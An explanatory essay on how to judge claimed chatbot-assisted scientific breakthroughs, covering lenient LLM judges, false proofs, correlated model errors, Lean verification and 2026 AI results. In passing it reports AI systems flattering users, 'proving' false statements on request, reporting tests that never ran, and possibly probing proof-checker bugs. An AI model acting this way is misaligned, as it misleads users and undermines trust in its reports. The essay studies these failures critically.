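The same chatbot's criticism deserves more attention than its praise, because it rarely criticises. Only 5 of the 19,985 claims it criticises are real, so its criticism lowers the chance that a claim is real from about 0.1% to 0.025%.

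A stricter chatbot would help more. If it praised half of the real discoveries but only 1% of the false ones, its praise would raise the chance that a claimed discovery is real to nearly 5%, so the claim would still probably be false.

A chatbot this lenient is plausible. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) had models judge feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. They recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but also accepted more than three-quarters of the invalid feedback. If they judged breakthroughs the same way, their approval would raise the probability that a breakthrough is real from 0.10% to at most 0.13%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes the extreme case of a judge that calls every answer correct, and so gives the same score however many are right.

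A chatbot that finds clear errors in everything gives Marta no more information than one that praises everything. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) asked three freely available models whether articles from eight journals contained "clear errors" in their methods, and instructed them to leave out anything they were unsure about. Depending on the model and journal, they reported clear errors in between 58% and nearly 100% of the articles on which they gave a clear answer. Thelwall checked some of these claims in 30 articles and found two that seemed plausible. Others were wrong or concerned trivial problems, such as a missing decimal point.

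### Can models find the flaw in a proof?

Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) tested what happens when a user asks for a proof of something false in *BrokenMath*. They took problems from 2025 mathematics competitions and had a model alter them into plausible but false statements. An International Mathematical Olympiad medallist checked the results, leaving 501 problems. GPT-5 produced a "proof" of the false statement 28.5% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 33.1% and DeepSeek-V3.1 70.1%. OpenAI and Google have released stronger models since then, so current rates may be lower.

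GPT-5 "proved" false statements more often when it couldn't solve the original problem. Among the problems that called for a proof, the rate was 47.2%, compared with 20.8% when it could solve the original. This is a concern for anyone with a supposed breakthrough, because the model probably can't solve a problem that nobody has solved.

Qwen3-4B, a small model, "proved" 55.5% of the false statements. When Petrov and colleagues asked it to prove the opposite, which was true, it tried to 97.7% of the time. Someone who asks only for a proof of their claim may therefore never learn that the model would readily have argued against it. Telling models to check the statement first reduced the number of false proofs, and roughly halved DeepSeek's rate, but didn't eliminate them.

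Models do better when their task is to look for mistakes. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on 26 mathematics and computer science papers with 29 known errors in equations or proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55% of the errors in a single pass. Google's specialised tool found 90%. It splits a paper into parts, reviews each in depth and checks the combined report with a web search.

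That is impressive, and a user who gets a specific objection from such a tool should take it seriously. A clean report is weaker evidence. If these tools miss errors in false breakthroughs as often as they did in the 26 papers, and never object to a real discovery, a clean report from Gemini would raise the chance that a breakthrough is real from 0.10% to 0.22%, or to just under 1% if the report came from the specialised tool.

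The tools do raise false alarms. In a trial at a conference on theoretical computer science, only 56% of the authors who answered a survey found the specialised tool's comments mostly or entirely factual, and Jayaram and colleagues acknowledge that it sometimes calls a correct proof wrong. *LemmaBench* (2026) found that models that grade proofs tend to reject them for imprecisions a human would ignore. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models against expert graders and concluded that even the best had considerable room for improvement.

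The 26 papers also came from researchers who could state a theorem precisely. Many false breakthroughs contain cruder errors, which should be easier to find. But chronoarithmics was mostly too vague to contain a definite error, and Marta's method has no error because it is just Fermat's method.

### Two chatbots, one mistake

A user might hope that a second chatbot's approval would settle the matter. It would help a lot if the two made unrelated mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. When each accepts a share *p* of false claims, it reduces to:

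share that both accept = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the two models' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the models always err on the same claims. Suppose each model accepts 10% of false claims. If their errors were unrelated, both would accept only 1%. In one of the study's measurements, based on activity inside the models, the average correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. At those correlations, both models would accept 4.2% of false claims if they came from the same family and 3.3% if they came from different families.

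So a second opinion still removes most of the errors in this example, but far fewer than the user might expect. Choosing a chatbot from another company makes little difference, and the models' accuracy matters more. In the actual tests, which covered 15 freely available models, two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for two from different families. A second way of reading the models' internal activity gave a tiny difference in the opposite direction.

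Models share errors partly because they are trained on much the same text in similar ways. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. The user's document can also mislead both chatbots. If Marta lists 50 numbers that her method factored and leaves out the 617-digit number that it didn't, every chatbot she asks will see only the 50 successes.

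Adding more chatbots soon stops helping. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine votes were equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine equally accurate independent judges would have been right 99.99% of the time. An answer counted as right if it matched the majority opinion of 100 people, and the test used sentences that people often read differently, so the figures may not carry over to proofs.

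### Asking until one says yes

Chatbots don't always give the same verdict twice. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that models were inconsistent when they rechecked the same proof, and that prompt wording affected the accuracy of all six models it tested. A reader of the LessWrong post also got conflicting verdicts on a long chatbot-written text that the reader called "AI slop". GPT-5 Pro judged it better than several well-known essays, but another prompt got it classified as the work of a crank.

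A hopeful user has many chances to get a favorable answer. Suppose a fairly good chatbot endorses 90% of real discoveries and 10% of false ones (these numbers are invented). One endorsement multiplies the odds that a claim is real by nine. But if the user asks in ten new chats and keeps the most favorable answer, a false claim has a 65% chance of getting at least one endorsement, assuming the answers are independent. A real discovery is almost certain to get one too, so an endorsement picked from ten chats multiplies the odds by only about 1.5.

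Nine rejections and one endorsement are good evidence against a claim, but a user who keeps only the endorsement loses that evidence. The same happens when a user rewrites the prompt or tries one chatbot after another until one endorses the claim.

Letting a model choose the best of several answers doesn't solve the problem either. Petrov and colleagues had Qwen3-235B write four answers to each false problem and pick the best one. Its rate of false proofs fell by only 8.4 percentage points, because it often chose a false proof over an honest answer.

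### Verdicts and arguments

Some LessWrong readers objected to deciding in advance how much a chatbot's answer should count. One argued that users should engage with the chatbot's arguments, since a criticism may be valid or may only show that the model has misunderstood a complex idea. eggsyntax replied that people who have been fooled have already had plenty of feedback on the details but lack an overall judgement. Without some commitment in advance, they can easily dismiss an answer they don't like.

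Both are right, but about different users. Brooks couldn't read the code that supposedly proved his theory, so a debate about its details would have left him relying on whichever chatbot argued better. Marta can check a specific objection herself. If a chatbot suggests trying a number whose factors are far apart, she can run the test, and the result won't depend on whether the chatbot is trustworthy.

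Reading the arguments also protects against a lenient verdict. *BadScientist* (2025) found that AI reviewers often flagged signs of misconduct in fabricated papers but still recommended accepting the papers. A user who read only the recommendation would have missed the warning.

Others worried that the test would reject good ideas that look foolish at first. The thought of discouraging a future Richard Feynman horrified eggsyntax too, but in eggsyntax's experience models still tend to give a project the benefit of the doubt. If so, the test is less likely to reject a real discovery, but a pass is also weaker evidence that an idea is good.

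One reader pointed out that models readily call an idea new when asked whether it is, and suggested asking them to search for earlier work instead. They need to search because their memory of the literature is patchy. Without web access, the three models in Thelwall's study failed to recognise at least 82% of 161 widely discussed articles that journals had withdrawn. Instead of asking whether her method is new, Marta could ask a chatbot to find earlier descriptions of it. That could lead her to a textbook page on Fermat, which she can read without trusting any chatbot.

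## What can experts, experiments and machine-checked proofs establish?

People who ask whether a discovery is "real" are usually asking several things at once: whether the claim is correct, new and important, and whether the person making it deserves the credit. Marta's factoring method is correct, and as far as she knows she thought of it herself. But a textbook page on Fermat would show her that the method is old, and it doesn't threaten anyone's encryption.

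No single check answers all four questions.

| Check | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | That a precisely stated theorem is correct | The theorem may say less than the claim in words |
| Experiment | Whether a prediction comes true | The prediction may be too vague to fail |
| Replication | Whether a result survives a change of team and equipment | The second attempt may share the first one's fault |
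| Literature search | That a claim is old | Finding nothing doesn't prove that a claim is new |
| Expert reader or referee | Errors, importance and debts to earlier work | Few referees check every step |
| Dated drafts and chat logs | Who contributed what, and when | Somebody else may have had the idea and not published it |

### What a proof checker certifies

A person or an AI produces a machine-checked proof by writing a theorem and every step of its proof in a formal language such as Lean. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the rules of logic. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes such a proof as one a computer has checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics.

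Ordinary proofs leave out steps that a trained reader can fill in, but Lean needs all of them. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines. Fermat, whose factoring method Marta rediscovered, probably had a false breakthrough too. He said he had a "marvelous proof" of this theorem, but according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, mathematicians now believe he was mistaken.

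A Lean check is the best available evidence that a mathematical claim is correct. It doesn't depend on the author's reputation, and it works equally well on an AI-written proof. But it applies only to the exact statement in the Lean file. In *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor warn that the check doesn't show "that the statement means what you think it means".

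### A true theorem with a misleading title

*A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) gives a two-line example. The first line redefines the plus sign to multiply whole numbers. The second states that 1 + 0 = 0, which is now true because 1 × 0 = 0. Lean's kernel correctly accepted the theorem, and Lean displayed it as "1 + 0 = 0".

That trick would fool few people for long, but a subtler version could fool Marta. Suppose her chatbot gives her a Lean file with the title "A complete method for factoring encryption keys". The theorem in the file is:

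If *n* is the product of two odd primes, there are whole numbers *a* and *b* such that *n* = *a*² − *b*² and *a* − *b* > 1.

This is true, and Lean would accept a correct proof of it. It also looks like what Marta needs. Since *a*² − *b*² = (*a* − *b*)(*a* + *b*), anyone who knows *a* and *b* knows the two factors. For 10,403, *a* is 102 and *b* is 1, so the factors are 101 and 103.

But the theorem establishes only that *a* and *b* exist. Fermat's method finds them by trying one value of *a* after another, starting with the smallest whose square is at least *n*, until *a*² − *n* is a perfect square. For 10,403, the first try works. For 10,409, which is 7 × 1,487, it takes 645 tries. If one factor of a 617-digit number is twice the other, it takes more than 10³⁰⁶ tries. Proving the theorem therefore doesn't show that the method is fast enough to break encryption.

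Professional work has similar gaps. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers produced by its models, and about 45% of them came with Lean code. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a Lean blog, reports that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't even state the paper's main result. One of those papers is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had said only that the code went with the papers, but a reader in a hurry could easily assume that it verified their main results.

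Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes the same problem on a smaller scale, in an audit of the 26 Lean files behind a personal website. Six different proof-checking kernels accepted all 26 files, but thirteen statements on the site's pages went beyond what the files proved.

Comparing a formal statement with a claim in words takes a person who can read both, and it can take a long time. The classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics, now has a formal proof whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. When the Xena Project post was written, its author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research papers that AI has translated into Lean, carries a warning that people still need to check that the code matches the words.

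If Marta's chatbot tells her that Lean has accepted her proof, she should first run the file herself, since chatbots sometimes report tests that never happened. She should also look for the word "sorry", a placeholder that lets Lean accept an unfinished proof with a warning. Then she needs someone who reads Lean to explain the theorem's statement to her. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends an extra tool, comparator, for any proof that might be misleading, including all unreviewed AI-generated proofs.

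### The false disproof of Collatz

The kernel can also be wrong. The Collatz conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, produced with AI assistance. Lean accepted it because of a bug in the kernel, and an independent checker called nanoda accepted it because of a different bug.

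Lean's developers had a fix an hour after receiving the bug report, but experts drew different lessons from the bug. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, writes that he doesn't know of a single case of an independent checker catching an error that the main kernel had missed. He compares the second checker to a spare car that you tow everywhere in case the first one breaks down, only for the spare to break down too. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, replies in effect that the false proof needed two separate bugs, and that nanoda's developers had already fixed theirs in the current version.

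De Moura is right that two checkers are harder to fool than one, but a capable model can search both for weaknesses, so the second adds less protection than it did when only honest mistakes were likely. His later *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) announces four additional kernels for Lean. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that its checking method cannot lead to a contradiction, provided that ordinary set theory is itself consistent.

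In November 2026, mathematicians used con-leche to recheck the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Breitner, who created con-leche, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he hasn't seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to. Marta therefore has much more reason to worry about the wording of her theorem than about the kernel.

### Proofs that nobody has read

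A Lean check can establish a theorem without showing that the argument in the accompanying paper is sound. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, doesn't correspond to the proof in the written paper. An AI that translates an argument into Lean succeeds when Lean accepts the result, so it may repair or replace a faulty step. The theorem is then proved, but the paper's own argument may remain unchecked.

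Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program could resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often translations go wrong.

A proof can also be correct without anybody understanding it, a possibility Terence Tao discussed in a 2026 essay. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, writes in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that he believes results verified in Lean, but that this is "basically an appeal to authority" until he has studied them. He has a point, but a Lean check is a better authority than a chatbot's opinion because anyone with a big enough computer can rerun the check and get the same answer.

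### The Aaronson–Ambainis proof

The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture had a formal proof and expert readers by the time the public heard about it. It dates from the late 2000s and concerns the limits of quantum computers, which can solve some problems with exponentially fewer looks at the input than an ordinary computer needs, typically when the input hides a repeating pattern. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis suspected that quantum computers can't save that much on yes-or-no questions about random inputs, which almost never have such a pattern.

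In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence published *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*. According to the company, its research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day of a run, and Lean accepted it. Four researchers who had proved a special case that August then read the full proof, called it "a huge result" and began writing a shorter version for other experts.

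In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) admits that he hasn't yet understood the proof of his own conjecture. He believes it because it has a Lean certificate and experts have gone through it. The certificate makes a hidden logical error very unlikely, and the experts can confirm that the theorem is the one people had been trying to prove.

That second job takes some knowledge, because the conjecture doesn't mention quantum computers. It concerns polynomials whose inputs are all 0 or 1 and whose values stay between 0 and 1. The new theorem guarantees that if the values vary by a reasonable amount, at least one input has a substantial influence on them, at least roughly 1/*d*⁶ for a polynomial of degree *d*. Aaronson and Ambainis had shown years earlier why this limits quantum computers, but a newcomer couldn't tell that from the formal statement alone.

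An expert's first impression would have been much weaker evidence. In 2019 two mathematicians, Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein, announced a proof of the same conjecture in a 19-page paper. In *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*, Aaronson wrote that it looked "very approachable and clear", though he hadn't studied it carefully. The proof turned out to be wrong.

People can badly misstate what a correct theorem implies. After the 2026 announcement, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos told his 137,000 followers that "the dream of quantum supremacy is dead". Aaronson replied that the theorem rules out only one kind of quantum advantage, which he and Ambainis had already conjectured didn't exist. The theorem doesn't affect the quantum algorithm for factoring large numbers, for instance.

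### Has anyone broken the new encryption?

Later that month Anthropic published results about lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the new encryption standards meant to resist quantum computers. Allan Brooks had told cryptographers in May 2025 that he had broken standards of this kind. Anthropic's papers contained a real attack, found by an AI, with proofs that Lean had checked. The standards are still safe to use, but Lean's checks couldn't have established that.

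A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions, and the encryption relies on certain problems about the grid being hard to solve. The standards use grids with extra algebraic structure because it makes the software faster. Anthropic's attack exploits that structure. As *n*, one measure of the grid's size, increases, the computation the attack needs grows much more slowly than experts had thought possible.

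The result is asymptotic, meaning it describes what happens as *n* gets very large. Suppose, with invented formulas, that an old attack takes 2ⁿ steps and a new one takes *n* to the power of 10 × log₂ *n*. The new attack takes far fewer steps at *n* = 10,000 (about 2¹⁷⁶⁶ instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰) but far more at *n* = 256 (2⁶⁴⁰ instead of 2²⁵⁶). A proof that the new attack needs fewer steps once *n* is large enough would be correct, but it wouldn't help a spy who faced the smaller grid.

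Something similar is true of the real attack. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the standards use fixed values of *n* between 256 and 1,024, far below the sizes at which the attack becomes worthwhile. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a 302-digit number, would fall far short of breaking the smallest keys. The panel adds that the two main standards get stronger by combining more grids while *n* stays at 256, so the attack's best feature doesn't apply.

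The panel advised organisations to keep switching to the new standards and to choose the highest security level they can support. It expects the attack to improve soon but doesn't know whether the improvements will affect the standards. The judgement about the proof's importance may therefore change, even though the proof will remain valid.

Outsiders can do little to check a result that hasn't been published. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly said that their unreleased models had found weaknesses, unrelated to the lattice papers, in some of the cryptography that protects the internet today. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government but haven't published them, so other people have to rely on the companies and the government, which at least had reason to check very carefully.

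### Tests that could fail

Claims about the physical world need experiments. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, the LessWrong post that supplied the earlier prompt for a second chatbot, makes this its second and more important step. That step requires a specific numerical hypothesis and an experiment that would disprove the hypothesis if it were false.

It also asks the author to preregister the experiment, which means publishing the prediction and the planned analysis, with a date, before collecting any data. Authors can do this for free on the website OSF. Preregistration matters because data can look impressive by luck. If someone analyses pure noise in 20 independent ways, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one "discovery" is 64%. With a preregistered plan, readers can see which of the 20 analyses the author chose in advance.

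The prediction must also be risky. Somebody who believes they can predict the stock market, as the man in the Danish case report did, could write down that a particular index will fall in each of the next ten weeks. If rises and falls are equally likely and the weeks are independent, a guesser has one chance in 1,024 of being right. Writing that the coming months will be turbulent would be a poor test, because that prediction can hardly fail.

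A simulation can show what follows from its assumptions but not whether they hold in the real world, though running one can feel like doing an experiment. Suppose a chatbot writes a simulation of an engine like Jacob Irwin's, in which the ship's speed is its acceleration multiplied by the time. At 10 metres per second squared, the simulated ship passes the speed of light after about 347 days. The program works and the graph is correct, but the ship passes the speed of light only because the chatbot chose a formula that leaves out relativity.

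It doesn't always matter who wrote the code. If a colleague picks a 617-digit number and Marta's program prints two factors, the colleague can multiply them to check the answer. The test is independent of Marta and her chatbot because the colleague chooses the number and does the multiplication.

Replication, where other people repeat an experiment, can catch faults that a team misses in its own work. In 2011 physicists on the OPERA experiment in Italy measured neutrinos, a type of subatomic particle, apparently travelling slightly faster than light. They repeated the measurement with a better beam and got the same answer. The error came largely from a cable that was loose both times. In 2012 a different detector in the same laboratory found no such effect. Nobody would call the OPERA physicists deluded, and they had published their result partly so that others could look for the mistake.

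### Does science need a hypothesis?

One reader of the LessWrong post objected that good science often doesn't start with a testable hypothesis. Astronomers survey the sky to see what is there. Some researchers build instruments, and others find a simpler theory that makes the same predictions as the old one. The reader thought that the post's requirements might look like a trick for winning an argument, and would shut out the people it was meant to reach. The reader thought it would be better to ask whether someone had done the hard work of making an idea useful to other scientists, which includes knowing the current state of the field.

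The post's author, eggsyntax, agreed with most of this but kept the advice. People who have fooled themselves often have ideas too vague to predict anything. If they read that a hypothesis is sometimes unnecessary, they would assume their own idea didn't need one.

The reader is right about science and eggsyntax is probably right about the audience, but their disagreement affects few of the claims made in the documented cases. Somebody who says they have broken encryption or can travel faster than light has already made a prediction, and calling the work exploratory doesn't excuse them from testing it. Pure mathematics is the main exception, since a theorem needs a proof, and eggsyntax leaves mathematics out of this step.

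### What referees check

A journal editor usually sends a submitted paper to a few specialists, called referees, who judge whether the argument is convincing, the methods suit the question and the result is new and interesting enough to publish. Referees rarely repeat an experiment or check every line of a long calculation. Acceptance therefore means that a few informed people found no fatal problem in the time they had.

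An audit of references gives some idea of what gets past them. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four large collections. Typing errors and gaps in the databases mean that some references always fail to match a real title, but the share that failed was stable until late 2022 and then rose sharply. Zhao and colleagues attribute the excess to chatbots. They estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming that the trend up to August continued to the end of the year.

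The method can't prove that any particular reference came from a chatbot. But the total is probably too low, because the matching was lenient about spelling and formatting and checked only whether a title exists. The audit also doesn't cover cases where authors cite real papers for claims those papers don't contain.

Zhao and colleagues also followed 2,241 biology papers with unmatched references from their first online version to journal publication. The published versions still contained 85.3% of the invented references. Referees evidently don't look up every source, and most don't see it as their job. Their reports may still be good on the points they did examine.

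Journals also vary widely in how carefully they referee papers. Aaronson once wrote of *Frontiers of Computer Science* that "publication there means nothing more than publication in viXra", a website that posts papers with almost no screening. Paying a journal with no real refereeing to print a theory provides no evidence that the theory is correct.

### What silence means

Most people who claim a breakthrough never reach a referee. They write to experts and get no reply. The experts may not have read the letter, so their silence doesn't show what they think of the claim. ChatGPT told Brooks that nobody answered because his findings were so serious. Someone less hopeful might conclude, also without knowing whether the experts had read his letter, that they found it worthless.

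Even a correct proof from a well-known sender can go unread. The computer scientist Henry Yuen proved a theorem about quantum games in 2016 and left open a stronger version, which remained one of his favourite problems. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen recalls that a researcher sent him a write-up of a solution, but "life was busy" and he hadn't looked at it by the time the news came out.

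Suppose an expert fails to answer 95% of letters that contain a real discovery and 99% of letters that don't (these numbers are invented). Silence then multiplies the odds that a claim is real by 0.95 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.96, which barely changes them. Twenty silent experts would halve the odds if each decided independently whether to answer, but they are probably all silent for the same reason, which is that they get too many such letters.

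An expert is more likely to provide evidence when asked a question that takes two minutes to answer than when sent a 40-page theory. Marta could ask, "Does this method differ from Fermat's?", and either a yes or a no would help her.

### Solved, but not for the first time

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, announced on social media that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems, which are questions left behind by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website that tracks the problems, called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found solutions that other people had already published. Bloom's site had listed the problems as open only because he didn't know of a solution. Weil deleted his post.

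The solutions were correct, and finding them was useful, because mathematical papers are hard to search and may describe the same problem in different words. But a Lean check of all ten would have passed without revealing that the problems had already been solved. Only somebody who knew where the list came from, or who read the papers GPT-5 had found, could have seen the mistake.

Finding one old paper with the same idea therefore shows that the idea isn't new, but a search that finds nothing may have used the wrong words. Invented references make searching harder still. Zhao and colleagues found that Google Scholar lists a growing number of papers that don't exist, because other papers cite them. Marta would have to open any paper she found and read the relevant page, because a title and authors in a search result don't prove that the paper exists.

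### Whose discovery is it?

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude agents had searched DNA databases and found a new enzyme system. It resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists have turned into a tool for editing genes. This was exploratory work of the kind the LessWrong reader had defended. By early October nobody knew what the enzymes do. Laboratory experiments could show this, and until they do, nobody can say how important the discovery is.

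Experiments won't settle who deserves the credit. A researcher who did his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen said the find was essentially the same as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He didn't allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that the search had involved more human guidance than Anthropic suggested.

No literature search could have found the Copenhagen work, because it wasn't in print. To settle the dispute, an independent reviewer would need the team's dated records and the full instructions Anthropic's staff gave the agents. Credit is also unclear in the Aaronson–Ambainis case, though nobody disputes the result. Aaronson says he doesn't know how much of the work Physical Superintelligence's own software did and how much came from Anthropic's model.

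The same question arises for anyone who develops a theory with a chatbot. Brooks suggested that numbers might change over time, and ChatGPT supplied the theory's name, its code and most of its applications. Marta's chat log would show whether she or the chatbot first wrote a number as the difference of two squares. If the chatbot did, Marta didn't rediscover Fermat's method, and the chatbot may have reproduced it from a textbook.

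## Do real AI discoveries make personal claims more credible?

In September 2025, the LessWrong post *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* argued that many more people had fooled themselves with a chatbot than had made a real breakthrough with one, so anyone who thought they had made one should begin by doubting it. Fourteen months later, a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. Results like that make some personal claims more credible than they would have been in 2025, mainly those that come with a quick test, but they add very little credibility to the rest.

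### Doubt as the starting point

The post's author, eggsyntax, listed warning signs but gave no count of either group. One sign is that the chatbot has confirmed the breakthrough, either in a discussion of more than eight turns or with memory switched on. Others are that the person has published no peer-reviewed research in the field, and that new terminology and words such as "recursive", "fractal", "quantum" and "coherence" are common. Several of these signs would also fit an amateur who was right, and eggsyntax treats them only as a reason to run some tests.

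One reader went further and doubted that anyone could do meaningful new research with a chatbot without noticing that chatbots can't produce or verify new ideas. The reader thought chatbots were useful only if the task was very easy, precision didn't matter, or the user could have done the work alone. eggsyntax replied that this was too strong, because judges in blind tests had rated some chatbots' ideas at least as highly as people's. The typical claimed breakthrough wasn't real, but that didn't rule out real ones in advance.

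The reader's rule was a reasonable guide to the chatbots of 2025. It is now plainly false.

### Two results from November 2026

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how irregularly the prime numbers are spread out. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that people claim to have proved it every year and almost all of them are wrong. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist who works at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had found a proof.

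Alpöge had guided Claude through months of attempts. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that he steered the search from a simpler mathematical setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge published only the Lean code, which is about 17 million lines long.

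Volunteers took about a day to confirm the proof, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched that statement, so he could not have proved something weaker under the same name. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several proof checkers accepted the result.

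The second result is about connecting the points of a network, such as 1,000 towns, with as little cable as possible. The set of links that does this is called a minimum spanning tree. Computers have found such trees quickly for decades, but nobody had a method that made no random choices and always finished in time proportional to the size of the network. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, 2026) gives such a method.

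They credit the main ideas to OpenAI's model 6.2 Astra, which they say worked "with minimal human intellectual intervention" (quoted in Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*). Their own contribution was to verify the argument carefully and then simplify it. Aaronson's wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent about two years on the same problem.

Aaronson mentions no confirmation beyond the three authors' own checking, so this result has less confirmation than the Riemann proof. Running the program on a few thousand networks wouldn't add much, because it could show that the method found the cheapest tree each time but not that it always will.

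These results show that AI can produce important new ideas. But in both cases the people involved knew the field, and nobody relied on the model's evaluation of its own work. So while the results show a lot about what number theorists can now do with Claude, they lend little support to the claim made by Marta, the engineer who thinks she has broken the world's encryption.

Expertise and a strong model aren't always enough either. On 25 November, Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford who also works for OpenAI, posted an 83-page quantum theory of gravity. He had spent months developing several of its calculations and proofs with GPT-6 Astra. Faisal (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra Helped Write a Quantum Gravity Theory* that physicists are split over whether the theory holds up. A proof checker could in principle confirm the theorems, but not that gravity behaves as the theory describes.

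### Answers that a stranger can check

At first, Carter Church looked a lot like the people in the documented cases. He is a 27-year-old AI engineer who needed to learn "very little" about code-breaking, and a chatbot told him it had solved something nobody had been able to solve in 217 years. In Live Science's *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon*, he says he initially didn't believe it.

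The letter went to one of Napoleon's generals, Auguste de Marmont, in March 1809, shortly before a war with Austria. Church gave GPT-6 Astra, a publicly available model, one prompt and one image of the letter. Six hours later, the model had produced a readable text that listed the positions of French and allied troops. Church then asked Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, to verify the text.

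Church calls the solution "mechanically testable", and anyone with the key to the cipher and a copy of the original can check it by hand. IT之家's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra破解拿破仑1809年密信，揭示战前军事部署* (2026) reports that the letter has about 1,300 cipher units written with 155 different symbols, some standing for letters and others for whole French words. Scholars had already identified 33 of the symbols. Each symbol appears about eight times on average and has to mean the same thing every time, so a wrong guess would spoil about eight places in the text. If GPT-6 Astra had made up a plausible letter from Napoleon's time, no single key would turn all 1,300 units into that letter.

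The test gets weaker as the message gets shorter. A message of five different symbols could mean "tiger", "bread" or "money", with nothing to show which was right. In the 1940s, the mathematician Claude Shannon worked out how much text is needed to leave only one sensible answer. An ordinary alphabet cipher in English needs about 30 letters. By the same reasoning, a cipher with 155 symbols needs roughly 230 if each symbol stands for a letter, and more if some stand for words, but Church had much more text than either case requires.

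A disputed case from September may illustrate the problem with short texts. Schneier (2026) reported in *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher* that Claude Fable 5.1 had solved a 370-year-old cipher, only two lines of numbers, in 44 minutes. Readers replied with a link to a claimed refutation, and one relayed a doubt from an unsourced Wikipedia passage about whether the lines appear in the original book. No such dispute has arisen among the people who checked the Napoleon letter.

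Factoring is even easier to check. The RSA challenge numbers are products of two large primes, published without the primes so that people could try to find them. The record had stood at 829 bits since 2020. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that it was broken twice in September. Eric Lu, of the software company Cognition, reached 862 bits with its Devin agent, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits with Claude. A sceptic can multiply the two factors on a laptop in well under a second. If the product matches the challenge number, the factorization is correct, regardless of who found it or what a chatbot said about it.

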